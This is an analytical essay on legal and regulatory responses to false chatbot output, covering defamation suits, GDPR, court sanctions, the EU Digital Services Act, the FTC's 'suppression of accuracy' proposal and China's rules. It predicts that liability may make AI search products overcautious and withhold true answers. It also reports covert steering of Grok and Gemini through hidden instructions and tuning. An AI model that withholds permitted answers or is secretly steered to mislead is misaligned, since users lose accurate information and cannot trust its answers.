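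Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has had more success so far. He alleges that Google's chatbots falsely accused him of crimes including sexual assault, and in July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss his case. Google relied on the Walters ruling, but the judge in that case had seen evidence about the warnings and the reader, and Adams had none yet. She added that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

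Starbuck also has a stronger argument about what Google knew. He says he complained publicly in 2023 and that Google's lawyers received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements he is suing over. If he can show that the letters identified the false claims and that the people responsible did nothing, he will have some evidence of malice.

Adams decided only that Starbuck's claims were possible, which is all that Delaware requires at this stage. Some of them rest on the chatbot's statements that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against political opponents. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he says constantly makes things up. Adams would not rule out that the statements were accurate, but they are poor evidence unless Google's records confirm them.

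Starbuck had earlier brought a similar case against Meta but later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The two sides settled in August 2025, and he went on to advise Meta on AI bias. A private settlement like this could give one complainant influence over how a chatbot treats political subjects, without a public ruling on what the chatbot got wrong.

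A federal case in Illinois also involves ignored complaints. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his new allegation that the false statements continued until late that month, long after he told Google about them.

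The solar company Wolf River Electric may have the best chance of winning substantial damages. It alleges that Google's AI Overviews falsely told customers that Minnesota's attorney general was suing it, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because the company seems not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. Wolf River puts its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and has since estimated total damages of $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court because Google had missed the deadline to move it to federal court. Damages on that scale would deter most companies, but they depend on one victim having a very large loss that it can document.

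### Defamation in German courts

German courts have been quicker to order corrections. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had claimed on X that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign group. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court had jurisdiction because the post was written in German, for German users, about a German association. Under German law a plaintiff can obtain such an injunction without proving malice or financial loss.

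The Munich Regional Court went further on 28 May 2026, treating claims in Google's AI Overviews as Google's own statements. The Overviews had linked two local publishers to scams, apparently by confusing them with other companies. The publishers sent Google a demand to stop, received no adequate response, and gave the court sworn statements that they had no connection with those companies. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports the court's reasoning that German law treats an ordinary search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it lists, but AI Overviews had made new claims that did not appear in the search results.

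Google argued that users know AI answers can be unreliable and can check the linked sources. A similar argument helped OpenAI in Georgia, but the Munich court rejected it because the summary was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be wrong. In the Georgia case, Riehl had a copy of the lawsuit and did not believe ChatGPT, while someone who searches for a publisher may read only the summary. Under a truthfulness standard, a general warning should not excuse every error, because companies could then comply just by adding one sentence to the screen.

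Under the injunction, published as LG München I (2026), Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The injunction covers only certain claims about the two publishers, so Google could obey it without making AI Overviews more accurate about other businesses. Google has announced an appeal.

Liability can also lead AI products to withhold useful answers. Manic (2026), in *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, expects AI search products to become more cautious and to stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. This would have protected the Munich publishers from a false accusation. But an honest business that AI search never mentions also loses customers, and it cannot sue for defamation over being left out.

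### Personal data

Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data (information about identifiable people) accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Anyone can demand a correction to data about themselves and complain to a national authority, without showing that somebody believed the error or that it harmed them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

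Accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose of the data. In *Deldits* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had to correct the gender it had recorded for a refugee, because the purpose of the register was to identify him. The purpose of a chatbot is harder to define. A developer might argue that its chatbot is a tool for drafting text and not a source of facts about people, but that would be hard to defend if the product answers factual questions and cites sources.

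Complaints by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, show how hard it is to correct a language model. In April 2024 it complained to Austria's data protection authority that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block information about the person, which would also have hidden true statements. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside correct details about his family and home town.

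By then ChatGPT could search the web and had stopped repeating the story about Holmen. But noyb argued that the false information might still be inside the model. A regulator that accepted this argument could require OpenAI to retrain the model, which is expensive and might not remove the error. A truthfulness standard avoids this problem because it covers only what a system states. ChatGPT complies if it no longer makes the false statement, even when users rephrase the question.

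### Invented citations in court

Courts have the most experience with one kind of AI falsehood, the citation of a case that does not exist. American federal rules require lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before they file a legal argument. A judge can punish a breach without a complaint from the opposing side or a finding that the false citation affected the result. Nonexistent cases are also easy to detect, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a case in a minute or two.

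In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them when challenged. Penalties have since risen. In 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. In Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco decided that fines were not working, so she removed three lawyers from a case and ordered them to show her decision to their other clients.

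Court filings that contain material invented by AI have still become more common. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material, which listed more than 700 worldwide by the end of 2025. That year he told reporters that the pace had gone from a couple of cases a week to two or three a day. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves. The database cannot show what share of all filings contain invented material, and because more lawyers and litigants now use AI, the number of cases could rise even if each user became more careful.

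These cases show a limit of the deterrence formula, which assumes that a company weighs a known fault against a known penalty. One of the lawyers in the Mata case said he had not realised that ChatGPT could invent cases. A higher fine does little to deter someone who does not know they are taking a risk. The courts also sanctioned the people who filed the documents, not the developer. That is appropriate for lawyers, who have a professional duty to check, but penalising the user would be much harsher on a voter who trusted a chatbot about a deadline.

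### Wider supervision

Some authorities now examine how companies manage false answers in general. In December 2025 a group of American state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. They defined delusional outputs as those that are false or likely to mislead the user, which would cover the Arizona deadline. Their main concern was harm to vulnerable people, such as users whose delusions a chatbot had encouraged. They asked for independent testing before release, published timetables for responding to such outputs, and warnings to users who had seen harmful ones. The letter only made requests, but the attorneys general can sue under state consumer laws, so it carries more weight than the letter election officials sent to Elon Musk about Grok.

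On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot under the strictest level of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content. The category covers services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that OpenAI has four months to comply. It must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including risks to elections, public security and users' health.

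The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for violating the act, and it fined X €120 million in 2025. But the act does not make a false statement illegal. The Commission would have to show that OpenAI had failed to assess or reduce a serious risk, and one wrong deadline would hardly prove that. A high error rate in the weeks before an election might, especially if OpenAI knew about it. The act also requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year, which creates the same conflict of interest as other schemes in which companies pay their own auditors.

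The FTC is investigating the largest American developers too. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Nothing in these reports suggests that the FTC is measuring how often the companies' chatbots give false answers. It has, however, separately proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy".

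### False statements that nobody can challenge

Applying each route to the Arizona deadline shows where the law stops:

| Route | Who can act | What they must show | Does it reach the Arizona answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised accuracy | FTC, state attorneys general | A misleading or unsupported claim about the product | Only if the developer advertised accuracy on such questions |
| Advice to customers | Customers, consumer regulators | Misleading conduct; for damages, usually also carelessness, reliance and loss | Doubtful, since a lost vote has no price |
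| Defamation | The person or company concerned | A false statement that damages their reputation | No, it refers to nobody |
| GDPR | The person concerned, data protection authorities | Inaccurate personal data | No |
| Sanctions for court filings | The judge | A lawyer's failure to check | No |
| Digital Services Act | European Commission | Failure to manage a systemic risk in the EU | No, but it could reach similar errors in European elections |

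Laws against deceiving voters do not close the gap. Minnesota, for example, bans spreading false information about voting only if the person knows it is false and intends to keep someone from voting. A law like this would not apply to the developers in the Arizona example, because none of them wanted voters to miss the deadline.

The same gap exists for false general statements about medicine, history or economics. A business will occasionally have a reason to challenge one. Heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that false AI answers can, under certain conditions, unlawfully obstruct competitors. A clinic might use that ruling against a false description of a treatment it sells, but businesses have no similar commercial reason to challenge a false account of the causes of the First World War.

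Many lawyers would defend this gap. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. The leading opinion warned that such a law would let the government list subjects on which it could punish falsehoods. Requiring a victim or a measurable harm limits that power, because officials cannot choose a disputed subject and prosecute whoever disagrees with them. The requirement also keeps trivial errors out of court and ensures that complainants have a reason to collect evidence.

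Alvarez concerned a person's speech, and courts may not protect software's output in the same way. Security Management reports that the Munich court denied free-speech protection to AI Overviews because an algorithm produced them. But people who use chatbots have their own interest in hearing unpopular claims, and a developer afraid of fines might remove those claims first.

The strongest reason to close the gap is that small harms can add up without giving anyone a reason to sue. If false answers about a medicine cost a million users $5 each, the total harm is $5 million, but nobody will go to court over $5. A group lawsuit could combine the claims, but each user may have received a different answer, and most will never learn that theirs was wrong.

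In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a legal duty for developers to reduce "careless speech", their term for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about any single answer than about gradual damage to science, education and public debate. They found that duties to tell the truth in European law mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state bodies, and that few would cover a general chatbot. They want open and democratic processes to shape the new duty, so that companies do not decide alone what counts as true.

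Their concept is broader than negligent falsehood, because an answer can count as careless if it leaves out a major point of view or hides uncertainty, even when every sentence is true. That would cover some of the omissions ISD found, but it would also give an enforcer much more discretion. Two honest officials could easily disagree about whether a summary of the minimum-wage debate represents all sides, and a developer could not know in advance which official would handle its case.

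A narrower duty would avoid much of this disagreement. Lawmakers could limit it to questions that an official source answers, such as voting deadlines, and require developers to correct an error within a few days of a documented complaint. Starbuck, Keene and the Munich publishers all say they complained to Google before going to court, so a deadline would have given each dispute a clear test of whether Google had corrected the error in time. Smaller fines could also deter developers from leaving errors uncorrected. Once an election office has reported an error, it can ask the public chatbot the same question every day. If this raises the chance of catching an uncorrected error from 5% to nearly 100%, a fine of slightly more than $2 million would deter as much as a $40 million fine did before.

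## When a government decides what counts as accurate

An enforcer that can fine a company for leaving a false voting deadline uncorrected could use the same power to make chatbots repeat a government's account of a war or a vaccine. In 2021, Evans and colleagues raised this danger about their own proposal. A political faction that captured a truth-judging body could censor true statements by penalising them, or spread propaganda by certifying only systems that repeat false ones. Even an honest body could entrench a mistaken belief.

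A government that captured a body enforcing truthfulness standards would probably achieve more with chatbots than with newspapers. It could change the answers that millions of people receive by imposing a rule on a handful of AI developers, whereas censoring newspapers means watching hundreds of editors. Readers may also notice when a newspaper changes its editorial line, but a chatbot user never sees the answer the chatbot would otherwise have given.

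An honest mistake could spread in the same way. On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Many scientists who study airborne particles disagreed, and during 2021 the WHO accepted that the virus can spread through the air. A certifier that had used the announcement as ground truth would have marked down any chatbot that sided with those scientists. Later models might then have learned the error from text that earlier models wrote. Evans and colleagues would let a system disagree with the consensus if it acknowledged doing so. That rule would have protected a chatbot that said the virus was airborne and acknowledged that this went against the consensus, but not one that correctly said it was airborne without that acknowledgement.

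Official sources are therefore a safer standard of accuracy for some questions than for others. An election office administers the deadline it publishes, whereas a health agency only describes what a vaccine does, so the agency can be wrong, and politicians can change what it publishes. Three digital-rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), cite the CDC's position on vaccines and autism as an example. The WHO's vaccine-safety committee reviewed 31 studies and five meta-analyses and concluded that, on the best evidence, vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC, the American public health agency, now rejects that conclusion as not "evidence-based". A standard that took the CDC's website as ground truth would penalise chatbots for repeating the committee's conclusion.

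### Truth as a condition of federal contracts

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It sets two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of ideological dogmas, and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless users ask for them or can easily see them.

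The truth-seeking condition resembles what Evans and colleagues proposed, and like their proposal it allows for uncertainty. The neutrality condition is easier to abuse, partly because the order's examples come from one side of American politics: critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order in a memo known as M-26-04, Vought's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It works as follows:

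1. Every vendor must supply a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, guidance for users, and a way to send feedback about answers that break the conditions.
2. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, for instance when the public will use the chatbot. It can request the model's hidden instructions, the kinds of answer that filters block, and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask about any changes the developer made to comply with rules from a government other than the federal one, which would include an American state.
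3. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to give their staff a way to report violations.
4. Contracts must make these requirements a condition of payment, so that an agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

The memo advises agencies not to demand a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It does not bind national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. It does not set a maximum error rate or specify a test.

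The Department of Energy (2026) turned the memo into a contract clause on 8 May. A contractor must promise that it used reasonable processes to make its system factual, such as suitable benchmarks and safeguards against invented content. It must document where the system is unreliable, test it for political bias with pairs of matching questions, and check compliance every year. If the department reports repeated inaccurate answers, the contractor must fix them at its own expense. If the contractor fails to correct a serious breach within a set period, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

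A customer can reasonably demand most of this, and it is more specific than a general call for truth. The department also tells its officials to include minimum accuracy thresholds when they invite bids, but lets them choose the figures. The clause does not yet apply to the contractors that run most of the department's national laboratories, because the department has not decided how the policy should apply to research.

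The clause's truth-seeking and neutrality principles can also conflict. By default, a system may not systematically "favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". A chatbot that correctly answers that Joe Biden won the 2020 election disfavours the view that it was stolen, which the White House has endorsed. An official could defend the answer under the truth-seeking principle or object to it under the neutrality principle, depending on whether they liked it. The department writes the clause, decides whether a contractor has broken it and withholds the money, although the contractor can challenge the decision in court.

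Even the digital-rights groups accept that a government may generally choose what speech it pays for. But if one model is cheaper to maintain than two, a developer may give every customer the version that suits the government.

### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

The purchasing rules affect only companies that want the government's business. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that would apply to AI developers in general. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, Trump had directed the commission to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

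The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) relies on the agency's existing power to act against deceptive business practices, which it has used against exaggerated claims for an AI-text detector. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains the theory. Companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems try to give accurate answers, so consumers expect them to. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal therefore misleads consumers. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices".

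A company could avoid liability by disclosing the other goal. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later advertising contradicted. The further the system departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be.

The FTC does not treat ordinary errors as deception. It attributes "hallucinations" to the limits of the technology and would act only if a company misrepresented how often they occur. Stating the outdated Arizona deadline would therefore be lawful. This approach is almost the reverse of the rule against negligent falsehoods, because the FTC would ignore careless errors and have to prove that a company steered its system on purpose.

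The FTC approved the proposal by two votes to none. The commission can have five members, no more than three from one party, but Trump had dismissed both Democrats in March 2025. The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. The statement remains a proposal until the commissioners adopt a final version, and even then the FTC would have to prove deception in each case. *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding guidance an agency can issue.

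### The case for the proposal

If a company advertised a chatbot as unbiased but secretly trained it to misstate crime figures whenever the true ones would help a party the company disliked, a regulator could call this deception without a theory of political truth. The training instructions would show the company's intent, and published statistics would show that the answers were false. Evans and colleagues worried most about this kind of strategic falsehood. The proposal would also restrict developers less than a truthfulness standard, since a company could keep training its chatbot this way if it told users plainly.

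Hidden steering has already distorted what AI systems produce. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers about unrelated subjects, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced historically false images, including Black and Asian soldiers in Second World War German uniforms, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people.

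Users can rarely detect steering themselves. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026), the FTC cites evidence that consumers accept AI output unchecked more than 90% of the time. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a foreign-policy institute's comment supporting the proposed statement, adds that people who see an AI summary in a search click on its sources only 1% of the time.

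Several critics of the FTC's argument accept that AI products have no exemption from the law on deception. They include Sayyed (2026), writing for the think tank TechFreedom, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which generally favours light regulation. They disagree with the FTC about what companies have promised and how far the law can reach.

### What companies have promised

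ICLE reviewed the terms of six AI providers and found that none promises perfect accuracy. OpenAI states that accuracy will never reach 100%, and xAI tells users not to rely on Grok's output as the truth. xAI also describes Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion", but ICLE thinks a court might dismiss that as a vague boast that customers can't enforce. A provider that never promised accuracy would not break a promise by suppressing it.

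This argument works well against a case over ordinary errors, but the FTC does not intend to bring one. It works less well against a case over steering, because a warning that a chatbot may make mistakes does not tell users that the company chose some of those mistakes. ICLE also concedes that terms of service cannot always correct a misleading impression.

The FTC's evidence about expectations is thin, however. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data showing that consumers expect systems free of undisclosed ideology. The FTC quotes Anthropic's claim that it trains Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure" alongside xAI's promise of "unfiltered answers". Someone choosing between those products may well expect them to answer differently. The FTC could show a sample of users the advertisements and ask what they expect, as regulators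 and companies often do in advertising disputes.

### Accurate compared with what

To prove that a company suppressed accuracy, the FTC would need some idea of how the model would have answered without the company's changes. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that no unaltered model exists for comparison. After its first round of training, a model has learned statistical patterns in text, including people's errors, and is bad at answering questions. Developers make it useful by training it further and choosing which answers to reward. These choices affect every answer, so there is no neutral version that the FTC could order a company to restore.

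Ideological motives are also hard to separate from practical ones. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) notes that the FTC itself describes AI systems as balancing accuracy with brevity, clarity and relevance. A developer that shortens answers for people on phones, for example, gives up some detail without any ideological purpose.

The argument about baselines holds for a model as a whole, but investigators can measure the effect of a particular change without a neutral baseline. They could ask the same model 500 factual questions with settled answers, once with a suspicious hidden instruction and once without it. If 2% of the answers were wrong without the instruction and 12% were wrong with it, the instruction would have reduced accuracy, whether or not the model was neutral to begin with. They could test the effect of a round of training in the same way if the company had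 kept the earlier version of the model. But this method needs an answer key, so it cannot show whether a summary of the abortion debate leans to one side.

*Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (Rozado and Tetlock, 2026) separates a system's viewpoint preferences, or which side it tends to take, from its epistemic integrity, which is broadly how well it handles evidence. A tester could check integrity by showing a model 100 flawed studies on gun control, each in two versions that differ only in which side the result supports. If the model finds the flaw in 80 studies when the result goes against the side it tends to take, but in only 50 when the result supports that side, it is applying a double standard. The tester can establish this without knowing whether gun control works.

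A truthfulness standard could therefore penalise double standards and false statements while leaving viewpoints alone. Asking the public to set the baseline would not remove viewpoints. Rozado and Tetlock warn, in a passage the digital-rights groups quote, that even a representative group of people rating a model's answers will probably reproduce their society's assumptions at the time. A standard based on those ratings would preserve those assumptions.

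### What free-speech law allows

The US Constitution would limit any American truthfulness standard. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a law against lying about military medals. Xavier Alvarez had said at a public meeting of a California water board that he held the Medal of Honor, which he knew was false. Six of the nine justices still voted to strike down the law.

Four of the six justices in the majority held that false statements have no general exemption from free-speech protection. The government can punish them in long-established categories such as fraud, defamation and perjury. Otherwise it has to show that a restriction is necessary, and other people can usually answer a lie with the truth. The other two justices applied a less demanding test and suggested that a narrower law might survive. In 2013 Congress passed a narrower law that punishes lies about medals only if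 the liar is trying to obtain money, property or some other tangible benefit.

A general fine for negligent falsehoods by chatbots would therefore face serious difficulty in American courts, because it would apply even without fraud or harm. A rule against giving false voting deadlines has better prospects. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures. But a chatbot's mistake is not meant to mislead, so the remark does not settle whether a state could fine the developer for it.

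Both ICLE and the digital-rights groups also rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The Court wrote that government has no business trying to "un-bias" private speech. The digital-rights groups ask how people would react if an agency told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a prominent notice that they put ideology ahead of accuracy. Unlike a newspaper's editorial stance, an AI system's hidden instructions are invisible to users, but that difference supports disclosure more than official judgements about accuracy.

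Judges have not settled how far these protections extend to chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is speech. Either way, the FTC would probably argue that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the Constitution does not protect, rather than the chatbot's answers. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which usually campaigns against regulation, replies that officials cannot separate fact from opinion as easily as the proposal assumes.

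Forcing companies to make disclosures raises another problem, because American law most readily allows the government to compel those that are factual and uncontroversial. A label such as "This chatbot puts ideology ahead of accuracy" is neither. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to publish their chatbots' hidden instructions instead. The text already exists, nobody has to agree on how to characterize it, and anyone could have spotted an instruction about South Africa. Publishing the instructions would not reveal bias that a model acquired in training, so it would not have exposed the bias in the crime-figure example.

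### Overriding Colorado's law

The FTC also wants to use its theory against state laws. Its main example is Colorado, which in 2024 required AI companies to take care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions. The legislature had already repealed those rules when the FTC published its proposal (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Their replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers must supply documentation, companies that use the systems must notify the people affected, and courts can divide the blame for unlawful discrimination between the developers and those companies.

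The FTC fears that a developer facing this liability will quietly distort its system's output. Suppose a hiring tool scores applicants by their expected performance. The developer adjusts the scores so that the tool recommends men and women at similar rates, and still tells employers that the scores only predict performance. That would mislead the employers. But Colorado's law does not require the developer to hide the adjustment, and a developer that disclosed it could obey both laws. ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes this impossible. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) adds that more than half of the states have AI laws and that these do not require ideological bias.

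The FTC would also have trouble overriding a state law with a policy statement, which has no legal force. The digital-rights groups cite the Federal Communications Commission's attempt in 2008 to enforce an internet policy statement against the cable company Comcast. An appeals court threw out the commission's order in 2010 because Congress had not given it that power. Executive Order 14365 also calls for legislation to override state AI laws, which suggests that its drafters knew a policy statement might not be enough.

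Critics on the left and right oppose the FTC's proposal for different reasons. The ACLU (2026) sees it as a thinly disguised attempt to displace state law. The R Street Institute, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), shares the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules but does not want federal officials policing what algorithms produce. Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *Public Comment re*, object to replacing many regulators of speech with one.

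### China's accuracy rules

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules requiring AI-generated content to be true and accurate. Every language model makes errors, so every provider would have been in breach, and the regulator could have punished whichever it chose. The final *Interim Measures*, in force since 15 August 2023, instead require providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The draft also required providers to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, whereas the final rules require them to take measures to improve it.

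The regulator kept the political duties strict. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values", and it may not incite subversion or damage the country's image. Chatbots that follow these rules refuse to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and they repeat the official line on Taiwan.

A technical standard from 2024 sets out how providers should test for compliance. People check the chatbot's answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The provider also needs a set of questions that the chatbot should refuse and a set that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. This is a sensible way to measure behaviour, and the 5% limit prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. A truthfulness certifier could use almost the same procedure. However, the procedure does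 not protect against censorship, because that depends on who writes the questions and decides which answers are acceptable.

Governments can also influence chatbots in other countries without such rules. FDD cites a 2026 study in *Nature* on how state control of the media influences language models, and says that chatbots' answers are more favourable to governments that censor dissent. It wants American companies to label answers that rely heavily on media controlled by adversarial states. Labelling would not require anyone to rule on what is true, but someone would have to decide which states are adversaries. FDD's examples of states that try to shape AI output include Qatar and Turkey, which is a NATO ally, so an administration could use the list to discredit media from countries it has a quarrel with.

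### Pressure on a private rater

Governments can still intervene when private certifiers judge accuracy. NewsGuard, which tests chatbots with known false claims, also sells ratings of news sites to advertisers that want to avoid unreliable ones. Some conservative outlets with low ratings accuse it of political bias. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an inquiry into whether groups had organised advertising boycotts.

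A few months later the FTC allowed the advertising company Omnicom to buy a large competitor, on condition that it did not direct clients' advertising based on publishers' political views. NewsGuard alleges that the FTC widened the condition to also cover ratings of accuracy and journalistic standards after lobbying by Newsmax, a conservative channel with a low NewsGuard rating. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions.

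The FTC has a legitimate reason to investigate companies that agree to boycott someone. But an advertiser that consults a rating before it buys ad space is an ordinary customer. If NewsGuard's account is right, the FTC made it harder for NewsGuard to sell its ratings even though it had found none of them false. A government could put similar pressure on a chatbot certifier by approving a developer's merger or awarding it a contract only if the developer stops using that certifier.

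Guidance without legal force can work in the same way. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of books it found objectionable. The commission could not ban books, but distributors withdrew the listed books to avoid trouble, and the court treated the lists as censorship. The digital-rights groups expect the FTC's proposal to have a similar effect because an investigation is expensive even for a company that would win in court.

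The groups also expect the FTC to enforce the policy selectively. They compare the government's treatment of xAI and Anthropic. xAI won a $200 million defence contract shortly after its model Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, while federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic, which Trump has called a "radical left, woke company". The comparison is suggestive, but the dispute with Anthropic also concerned the limits it sets on military use, and the groups were predicting how the FTC would apply a policy it had not yet adopted.

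### Which safeguards would have held

Narrow scope does the most to limit capture. A faction can apply a standard like "accuracy" or "core socialist values" to any answer, but it can do little with a law that covers only voting deadlines. Even simple facts can become political, as the result of the 2020 election has, so lawmakers should name the source of the answer in the law. If the law named the National Archives' record of the electoral vote, the correct answer would remain that Biden won, and an official who wanted another answer would have to falsify the record or persuade the legislature to change the law. Narrow scope offers protection only as long as lawmakers want it to, because they can widen the law later.

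Opt-in schemes and competing certifiers would also help. If one certifier began to favour a party, developers could move to another, and users who distrusted all certificates could ignore them. China's rules are mandatory for public services, so neither option exists there. But competition can also give each party its own certifier, which approves whatever that party's supporters already believe. An accreditor could require every certifier to pass the same test on questions with undisputed answers, but the accreditor would then become the main target for capture. NewsGuard's experience also suggests that a government can weaken a voluntary scheme by pressuring its customers.

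Published reasons expose bad decisions, but much of the pressure in these cases came from demands for documents and threats of investigation, which produce no ruling to criticise. An enforcer should therefore publish how many complaints it receives about each company, how many it investigates and why it closes the others. If the FTC had to do this, outsiders could check whether it treated complaints about Grok and Claude the same way. Checking random samples of answers from every company's AI systems would also help, because the enforcer could not examine only the companies it disliked.

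Courts can stop officials who exceed their authority, as they stopped the Federal Communications Commission in the Comcast case. That case took about two years, and a company may prefer to change its chatbot quietly instead of suing. Companies also have little reason to sue when the change costs them nothing, even if it deprives users of a true answer. A law could let users and researchers challenge an order that makes chatbots withhold or alter answers. These challenges don't work where courts cannot rule against the government on political speech.

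Separating the standard-setter from the enforcer prevents an official from rewriting a rule to catch a particular company. The Energy Department combines the two roles, and the FTC would combine them if it adopted its own definition of suppressed accuracy and then investigated companies under it. Europe separates them, but a committee that outsiders cannot easily examine does much of the drafting. Formal separation offers little protection if one person can replace the leaders of both bodies. The FTC's rule on party balance limits how many seats one party can hold but does not guarantee any to the other, so it did not prevent a commission with no opposition members. A stronger rule would require votes from both parties' appointees before the body could penalise anyone, though this could leave the body unable to act.

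### Whom the public would trust

Surveys rarely ask who should set a truthfulness standard for AI, but some ask about similar roles. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 51% of Americans wanted the government to restrict false information online even if this limited people's freedom to publish and find information, down from 55% two years earlier. Support for technology companies doing so was 60%, down from 65%. Support for a government role fell mainly among Democrats, whose party had lost control of the government between the two surveys, so many people's answers seem to depend on who would be in charge.

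People outside the United States are also wary of the largest AI powers. Across 25 countries that Pew surveyed in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate the use of AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. A median of 55% trusted their own country. Among Americans, 44% trusted theirs and 47% did not. Pew asked about regulation in general, and people may be less willing to let the same bodies decide what is true.

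Scientists have wider support. In late 2024, 76% of Americans told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists to act in the public interest, including 88% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. A panel of scientists would begin with the confidence of most people in both parties, but it could lose some of that confidence if it ruled on political disputes.

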